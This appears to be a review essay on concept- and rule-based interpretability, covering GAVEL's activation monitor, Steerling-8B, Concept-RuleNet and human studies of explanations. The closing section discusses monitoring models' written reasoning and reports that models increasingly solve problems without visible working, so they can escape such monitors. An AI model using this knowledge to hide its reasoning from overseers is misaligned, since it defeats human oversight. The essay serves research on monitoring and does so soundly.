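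Even the near-zero false-positive rates on the matched dialogues may not be stable. Rozenfeld and colleagues reported rates of 0.00 for both racism and e-commerce scams in their main results, but 0.09 for racism and 0.14 for scams when they used the same attention outputs in a comparison of activation types.

The presence vector is one likely source of false alarms because it covered the whole conversation in the experiments. A user who asks for a threatening line of dialogue for a thriller and later asks about a tax return could set off the tax-scam rule, since the rule is propositional and cannot require the threat to be *about* tax. False alarms also become more likely as the conversation gets longer. If the detector wrongly found "threaten" in 1% of passages, independently, the chance of at least one false detection in 100 passages would be 63%. Shorter windows would help, but they could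 miss scams that develop slowly. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave better windows to future work.

Grounding is also a concern, because the detector learns "threaten" from a model told to think about threats, which is not quite the same as a model making a threat. The harmless dialogues on related topics partly test this distinction. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the example texts and the test dialogues, so the detector may have had an easier task than it would with real users.

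Some of the rules are also broader than their names. The rule for election propaganda is "create content ∧ electoral politics", which also covers a neutral summary of an election result. That might suit a company that bans all political content, but banning only propaganda would require another concept.

GAVEL's rules determine when the monitor raises an alarm. They do not produce or explain the model's text. The monitor is similar in this way to the alarm that stops a car when a probe detects a pedestrian. A developer could connect GAVEL's alarm to an action, such as stopping the reply or steering the activations, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. They also did not test how well the monitor withstands people who deliberately target its concepts.

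### Rules beside a text classifier

Researchers have also built concepts into the models themselves. According to *CLMN*, Tan and colleagues were the first to try adding a concept bottleneck to a pretrained language model, in 2024. They placed the concept layer before the final label, as Koh and colleagues had done for images. The model predicts the label from these concepts, but the concept layer can lose information, and no rule links the concepts to the label.

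*CLMN*, from October 2025, describes a system that avoids the loss of accuracy by giving the model two outputs. The task is to rate restaurant reviews using concepts such as food, service and noise, each of which is positive, negative or unknown. The final label comes from the ordinary text features together with concept embeddings. In parallel, polarity and relevance networks like those of the Deep Concept Reasoner build a rule, and this rule gives a label of its own. The table shows the accuracy of each part:

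| Language model | Without concepts | Final label | Label from the rule | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5% | 69.3% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| RoBERTa | 71.2% | 71.6% | 64.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-2 | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| LSTM | 47.5% | 47.2% | 38.1% | 75.7% |

The final label is about as accurate as it is without concepts because the model can ignore the rule. The rule only describes the output, and the paper does not report how often the two agree. For BERT, the accuracies of the rule and the final label are consistent with agreement on anywhere from about 35% to 96% of the reviews.

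In another experiment, BERT was trained without the part of the objective that concerns the rule. The accuracy of its rules fell to between 8% and 20%, while the accuracy of its final labels stayed at about 69%, so a user would have seen mostly correct ratings alongside mostly wrong rules.

The rule can also be accurate when the concepts are wrong. Without concept labels, BERT predicted only 26% of concepts correctly, worse than guessing among three values. Yet the rule's accuracy was 67.3%, two percentage points higher than with the labels. The concept embeddings evidently carried information about the rating that was unrelated to food or noise. The rule's stated formula makes this easier because it combines only polarity and relevance. The Deep Concept Reasoner also included each concept's truth degree, but here the score that a person reads affects the rule only indirectly.

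### Concepts that act on every token

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a model that generates text, rather than classifying it as in review labelling, and has concepts built in from the start of training. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a *diffusion* language model, which works through masked text one block at a time and can fill in several tokens at once.

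The company's technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a concept module between the main network and the output layer. At each position, the module splits the activation vector into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The second, û, is the same sum for unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is what the concepts don't capture. The output layer is linear, so each possible token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions.

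Suppose the score for "whale" is 3.5, of which the concept "Marine Sea Life" contributes 2, other concepts 1 and the remainder 0.5. Setting "Marine Sea Life" to zero inside the module then lowers the score to exactly 1.5. The effect of removing a concept can't be predicted with this certainty from a probe. But the module combines concepts in a weighted sum, without logical rules, so a reader gets a list of contributions instead of a condition such as "threaten and taxation".

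By Guide Labs' own measure, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions, and the remainder accounts for the other 12.4%. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* therefore goes too far when it describes the module as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

The explanation also begins late in the computation. The module shows that "Marine Sea Life" raised the score for "whale", but not why the main network activated that concept. Guide Labs acknowledges that its guarantees do not make the whole model understandable. In the forum thread *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that the training could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The sum answers part of this objection, because each concept does change the token scores. It does not show that the concept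 matches its label, or that the decision in the earlier layers depended on it.

#### Labels for passages, concepts for tokens

Labelling every token would be impractical, so Guide Labs labelled passages, typically of about 150 tokens. The model gives the concept an activation kₜ at each token t, and training compares the label with

1 − ∏(1 − kₜ)

This is the probability that the concept occurs at least once if the tokens are independent. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One high activation is enough to make the probability high, which suits a concept that takes up only a few words. But 150 tokens with activations of 0.01 also give 0.78, so a model can match the label without locating the concept in any particular tokens.

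To limit leakage, Guide Labs always replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones at the start of training, then did so less often later. It also penalised overlap between the known and unknown parts.

#### Steering with the concepts

A user can amplify or suppress a concept without retraining. To amplify it, the software adds the concept's vector to the activations from a chosen layer onwards. Unlike a change made to the concept inside the module, the added vector passes through several nonlinear layers first, so the exact sum no longer predicts the result and someone has to check the text.

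Suppression subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of tokens the concept favours. Simple subtraction also raises the scores of tokens the concept disfavours. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept about publishing, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" rose. The released method therefore lowers only the scores that the concept had raised.

*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents an invitation-only chat platform built on a version of Steerling that follows instructions. A panel lists the concepts behind each part of a reply, and users can search for a concept and adjust it. In one example, amplifying "Marine Sea Life" made an answer about African animals cover fish. In another, the model described a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender neutral.

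One description can't support Plant and Guo's conclusion that the second change gives more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. A model can stop writing gendered words and still judge applicants differently, and the suppressed concept is about nouns for people, not about gender or merit. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes the same approach for harmful replies, where a developer identifies and suppresses the concepts behind a reply. Successful examples would not show how often suppression fails or what else it changes, and both matter more for safety than whether it can work.

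### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules, as in *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). For each class, a vision-language model lists things visible in sample training images. GPT-4o-mini then proposes concepts from these lists and joins up to three of them with "and" to make a rule. For a new image, a vision-language model answers a yes/no question about each concept, and the probability of "yes" becomes that concept's truth degree.

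The system uses Gödel logic, so a rule scores as high as its weakest concept and a class as high as its best rule. The final score is

(1 − λ) × (the model's own score) + λ × (the rule's score)

with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. In one case, the model on its own gave the correct type of blood cell, a basophil, a probability of 0.48, and gave another type 0.52. The best rule for "basophil" scored 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.715, and the system chose correctly. The rule therefore drives part of the output.

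Earlier work, Symbol-LLM, wrote rules from the class names alone. The table compares the accuracy of the two approaches when LLaVA-1.6 both classifies the images and checks the concepts:

| Images | Model alone | Rules from class names | Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 10.1% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Skin conditions | 36.7% | 38.2% | 48.7% |
| Land use (UC Merced) | 38.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
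| Land use (WHU) | 27.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Plants and animals | 61.3% | 61.3% | 63.5% |

The gains are real but often start from very low accuracy. The blood-cell dataset has eight classes, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A model that does worse than this on its own may not reliably detect the cell features named in a rule. The rules also depend on the unexplained part of the system. With another model on the UC Merced images, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 48.0%.

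### Where the concepts come from

Concept-RuleNet also shows that a language model can propose concepts that aren't visible in an image. Given only the word "basophil", the model proposed "presence of allergic response". Basophils play a part in allergies, but a picture of one cell can't show an allergic response. For satellite images of dense housing, it proposed "high demand for housing". Such concepts sound relevant and make readable rules, but no detector could find them in the image. Showing the language model what the training images contain made its concepts more likely to be present in new images, although another vision-language model judged whether they were present.

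Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from a specific kind of misuse and defining only the concepts needed to detect it. If concepts are too narrow, every variant of hate speech needs its own concept, and if they are too broad, the false alarms return. They also released a tool that uses language models to write concepts, example texts and rules from a description. Without manual work, the tool produced rules that caught 97% of cases in an existing test set on political risk and about 94% in one on hate speech. A developer can change a rule over existing concepts immediately, but the detector needs further training to recognise a new concept.

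Guide Labs instead drew its list of concepts from text. A language model tagged 44 million passages with 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, named by a language model. A smaller model then labelled the training text with them.

The company asked people to check some of the names. Nine annotators, shown only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts, found a clearly recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and noise in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated the fit of the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The names are therefore about as good as the word lists allow, though many of the lists are unclear. The labels on the training text are weaker. On new passages, a language model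 rated their relevance 2.94 out of 5 on average.

Even a list of this size leaves gaps, so Steerling also has unknown concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that these include British spelling and a single concept for "you" across six languages. Someone has to name the unknown concepts after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

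A longer list of concepts covers more text but makes rules harder to manage. GAVEL's 23 concepts form 253 pairs, few enough that a person could consider each one as a possible rule, while Steerling's 33,732 concepts form about 569 million pairs.

### Small models and frontier systems

All of these experiments used small models by the standards of 2026. BERT, the main model in the restaurant experiments, has about 110 million parameters. Rozenfeld and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion, and Steerling has 8 billion. Developers rarely publish the sizes of the leading models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

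GAVEL's rules and example texts can be used unchanged with a larger model because they are only text, but its detector can't be, because each model has its own activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations, which suggests that detection might improve with model size. The models they tested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to settle this.

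Guide Labs studied size more systematically by training a series of smaller models with and without the concept module. The penalty for adding the module did not grow with computing power. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the company estimates that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the company's own measurements. Other researchers can run the model but can't easily repeat the training, because Guide Labs released it for inference only.

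Concepts also accounted for more of the output as the models grew. Based on the smaller models, Guide Labs predicted that concepts would account for 91.9% of Steerling's output, and the actual figure was 87.6%. Guide Labs used 7.6 × 10²² operations for Steerling, roughly 250 times as many as for the largest of the smaller models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, another 130-fold increase.

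## Whether rule explanations help people, and the dispute over the approach

A rule can describe a model perfectly and still be useless to the person who reads it. To show that a rule makes a model more transparent, researchers have to show that people who have the rule are better at some task, such as predicting the model's outputs, finding its errors, or correcting it, than people who don't. Few researchers have run such tests. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation methods varied widely across the 273 studies in their review, and that experiments with people were scarce. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, who reviewed conference papers from 2021 and 2022, say that researchers generally judge for themselves whether their own systems are interpretable.

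### What the experiments measure

Someone who does well with a model's help may not understand the model. Anyone who knows the rules of the road can guess that a driving system will stop at a red light, even without an explanation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore separately measures how well participants do the task with the model's help, whether they understand its logic, and whether they can tell where it performs badly. The last test uses a model trained on reduced data. The correct answers are the ranges of input values where this model differs most from one trained on all the data, which participants can't find from general knowledge of the subject alone.

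Other studies test only whether people recognise the concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted, chose the best match from five candidate explanations, and described the concepts they recognised in a word or two. This can reveal concepts that nobody can name, but a person who recognises "striped" may still not know how the model uses that concept.

Experiments that ask people to predict a model's outputs come closer to testing transparency. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had people infer a text classifier's outputs from concept explanations. They were right 98.3% of the time on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles with the paper's own method, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an older method, Concept-Shap. People given no explanation did worse than with either method.

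These gains may overstate how much people learned about the classifier, because they saw an explanation of the same output they were guessing. If the explanation for a beer review lists "pleasant aroma", it nearly reveals the rating. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a stricter design, in which participants first study explanations and then predict the model's outputs from images alone. The study also includes a control group that sees no explanations.

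### Doctors and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested people working with concept bottleneck models. In the larger of its two studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack each. From the second game on, a model suggested moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some participants saw only the suggestion, others also saw the concepts, and others could change the concepts with sliders and watch the suggestion update.

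Half of the participants had a model that was 98.9% accurate on test images, and the other half had one that was 81.3% accurate. The table shows how often participants chose the best move, according to a standard strategy guide:

| What participants had | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
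| Concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Without any model, participants chose the best move 74.4% of the time. (Two more groups also had heat maps of the image, and their scores were between 83% and 87%.)

Furby and colleagues conclude that seeing the concepts improved accuracy, based on a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.042. This is weak evidence because the groups had about 13 people each and the study made several such comparisons. It is weaker still because the participants in the third row of the table, who saw the same concepts but left the sliders alone, did only slightly better than the suggestion-only group with one model and slightly worse with the other. These participants were self-selected and may have differed from the suggestion-only group in other ways, but a robust benefit should have appeared among them too.

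The sliders had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, and about two-thirds of the changes were experiments to see how the model would react, or at least weren't clear corrections of an error. The earlier simulations by Koh and colleagues supplied true concept values and applied them in a useful order, whereas real users made two or three changes at a time. Their changes often made the concepts more accurate, but improved the suggestions of only the less accurate Blackjack model.

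In the other study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on seven of them. The doctors were right 78.3% of the time. Because they all used the model, there is no way to tell whether it helped. The doctors changed concepts 93 times, but only 14 of those changes altered the model's diagnosis.

On images where the doctors changed no concepts, they agreed with the model's first answer 81.8% of the time, which is more often than the model was right. On images where they changed a concept, they agreed with it 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model to the right degree, but the doctors may just as well have changed concepts when they already disagreed with the model.

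Corrections have worked better where users had information the model lacked. Furby and colleagues describe a recommender system that let people edit the concepts it used to suggest documents, and these edits improved its accuracy by 20% to 47%. People know their own interests, so they are well placed to correct these concepts. In another study, the data had changed since training, and participants chose which concepts the model should stop using. Their choices worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than retraining the model.

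### When explanations hide mistakes

In the largest experiment that Stan and colleagues discuss, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested 3,800 participants and found that people who could see how a model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. This was probably because the extra information overloaded them and they anchored on what the model showed them.

Rules may be especially risky as explanations because people find them convincing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made users rely more on a model's predictions, including wrong ones. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite research in which explanations made joint human-AI decisions faster but less accurate. They also cite evidence that explanations can help novices without necessarily helping experts,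 who are most likely to check medical or legal decisions.

Studies can measure this harm directly. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 participants saw product images with a model's verdict on whether the product was defective and an explanation of that verdict. An explanation counted as misleading if the participant found it helpful but judged the verdict wrongly. This happened in 3.1% of responses for the concept-based system, less often than for two systems that gave free-text explanations. The measure also depends on how often each system is right, since a more accurate system gives people fewer errors to accept. Even so, more studies should report it, because a helpfulness rating alone would count a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer as a success.

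### How long a rule people can follow

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists several measures of a rule set's complexity: the number of rules, the number of terms in the longest rule, how often terms repeat, and how many different concepts appear. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says that reasoning about a model becomes extremely hard as rules and conditions multiply, but that nobody had fully investigated how much each factor matters. Stan and colleagues mention the old psychological estimate that working memory holds about seven items, and note that a decision tree ten levels deep can overwhelm a layperson. Such a tree can have 1,024 paths, each a rule with ten conditions. People can apparently cope with longer lists of plain concepts, since Furby and colleagues cite a study whose participants preferred to see no more than 32.

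The layout of rules, as well as their length, affects how easily people understand them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than a chain of if-then-else rules. A likely reason is that the fifth rule in a chain applies only if the first four don't, so a reader has to check those four first. In another study, people who had to find the conditions for a particular action did better with structured text than with trees or tables.

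Naming part of a rule can shorten it. For example, a driving rule that keeps repeating "pedestrian or cyclist or animal" could define "road user" once and use that instead. But each new name is also one more idea to keep in mind. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tested this trade-off with people.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, argue from the literature and about 3,000 crowdsourced judgments that longer explanations may be more convincing than shorter ones when all else is equal. They connect this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge "A and B" more likely than A alone when B seems to fit. An extra condition can make a rule seem more informative even if it adds nothing. Developers who choose rules by how plausible users find them could therefore end up with rules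 that are harder to check.

A short, accurate rule can still leave out what the reader needs to know. Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues give an example in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report of a July 2025 seminar of 34 researchers. A system recommends the drug sunitinib to a patient, with the explanation that the patient has cancer, anti-cancer drugs treat cancer, and sunitinib is an anti-cancer drug. This is true, but a doctor needs to know why this drug suits this patient. Naming the type of kidney cancer and the guideline that recommends sunitinib for it would help the doctor, while a drug developer would want the molecular mechanism instead.

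### The argument from reliability

Readability is one argument for combining networks with rules, and reliability is another. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues that the combination would fix unreliability that larger models and more computing power have not fixed. Language models build each step of an answer on earlier ones, so small errors accumulate. Having the model write out its reasoning doesn't solve this, in his view, because the same network produces every step. He cites research in which changing only the names in a problem greatly affected performance.

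Symbolic rules can be chained without losing precision. Given A → B, B → C and C → D, a reasoner can go from A to D, and the same holds for a chain of a thousand rules. First-order rules also extend beyond the training data. If a network learns from towers of blocks that "taller than" is transitive (if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, X is taller than Z), the extracted rule applies to towers of any height, and also to numbers. D'Avila Garcez therefore proposes repeatedly training a network a little, extracting rules, reasoning with them and putting the results back into the network.

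This argument shows that applying rules adds no error, but the rules themselves may still be wrong. If each of ten extracted rules holds in 95% of cases, and their failures are independent, all ten hold together only about 60% of the time. D'Avila Garcez does say that extracted rules describe a network only up to their fidelity, but his claim that having them eliminates the accumulation of errors is too strong.

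He acknowledges that extracting rules is the main bottleneck and may be impossible for networks the size of language models. He proposes extracting them from small parts of a network while it is still training. So far, the evidence for this comes from small experiments, such as Wagner's with the quagga and the family tree.

Stein and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the bottleneck by using a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, for perception, so that only the symbolic part has to be built. Hitzler and colleagues describe a broader family of such systems, which combine a generative model as the neural component with rules, constraints or a knowledge graph. This division helps with grounding because a model that has already learned the concept "pedestrian" doesn't have to learn it through a driving rule, so it can't pick up a reasoning shortcut from that rule.

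The foundation model can still get the concept wrong, as vision-language models did when Debole and colleagues had them label simple coloured shapes. The reader also sees only the last step, because nobody can read how the foundation model decided that there was a pedestrian. I expect better models to reduce the first problem but not the second.

### Three objections

Researchers who favour the approach raise some of the sharpest objections to it, including that a large set of rules is no easier to read than a network. Stan and colleagues accept that a huge rule list can be hard to understand, and Hitzler and colleagues say that chains of symbolic reasoning are not automatically intelligible. The usual reply is to group conditions into larger concepts, or to show only the rule that applied and let users ask for more. That helps someone understand one decision, but it doesn't tell them what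 the model will do next time. A better reply is that large rule sets are useful for verification even when they fail as explanations, because a computer can check rules that no person could read through, as Debot and colleagues did with their rulebooks.

A second objection is that a list of concepts chosen by people limits what a model can do. Stan and colleagues concede that a bottleneck model cannot use concepts outside the list. Concept embeddings, neural rule selectors and unnamed extra concepts recover much of the lost accuracy, but they make the explanation less complete. Stan and colleagues reply that in high-stakes settings many people would accept a model that is 1% or 2% less accurate if they could audit it. That trade is reasonable for a credit decision with a few dozen relevant factors, but nobody knows how much accuracy a general-purpose assistant would lose.

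The third objection is that the strongest AI systems have advanced without concept-level rules. D'Avila Garcez acknowledges that the industry's leaders have not adopted neuro-symbolic AI as a mainstream method, but he replies that it has proved its value in systems such as Google's AlphaGeometry, which adds symbolic search to a neural network. He also counts language-model agents as neuro-symbolic when they are combined with symbol manipulation, such as running code. These examples support his claim that symbols can improve reasoning, but give little support to the claim about transparency. The symbols are in the proofs and programs that the models write, which don't reveal which concepts inside the network led to them.

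Hitzler and colleagues call the work on explanation "still exploratory" and say that future research must show that it improves decisions and trust. The experiments with doctors and card players suggest that much remains to be done.

### Reading a model's own reasoning

Developers of the leading models have mostly taken a simpler approach to transparency, which is to monitor the reasoning that these models often write out before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one frontier model typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text so that it can stop an agent before harm occurs.

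This has advantages over concept rules. Nobody has to list the concepts in advance, and the text can describe a plan that no existing rule covers. It also works on the largest models, while experiments with concept rules have used small ones. Limits on human memory matter less because the reader is usually another model.

The weakness is that nothing forces the text to contain the reasoning that produced the answer. A model can only be monitored this way if it needs to write its reasoning down, and that need is shrinking. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence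 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

This strengthens the case for looking inside the network, but not necessarily for using rules to do it. A monitor such as GAVEL reads activations, so it could in principle detect a concept that the model never writes down. But Rozenfeld and colleagues tested it only on misuse that appeared in the text. A model that works out a plan silently might represent "threaten" differently, or might use concepts outside the list of 23. A bottleneck model offers a firmer guarantee, but leakage weakens it, and nobody has built such a model at the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

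Written reasoning and concept monitors also fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. Written reasoning can leave out a step the model took, while a concept monitor can miss anything its designers didn't think to name. If the monitor detects "threaten" but the written reasoning never mentions a threat, a developer can start by investigating that mismatch.
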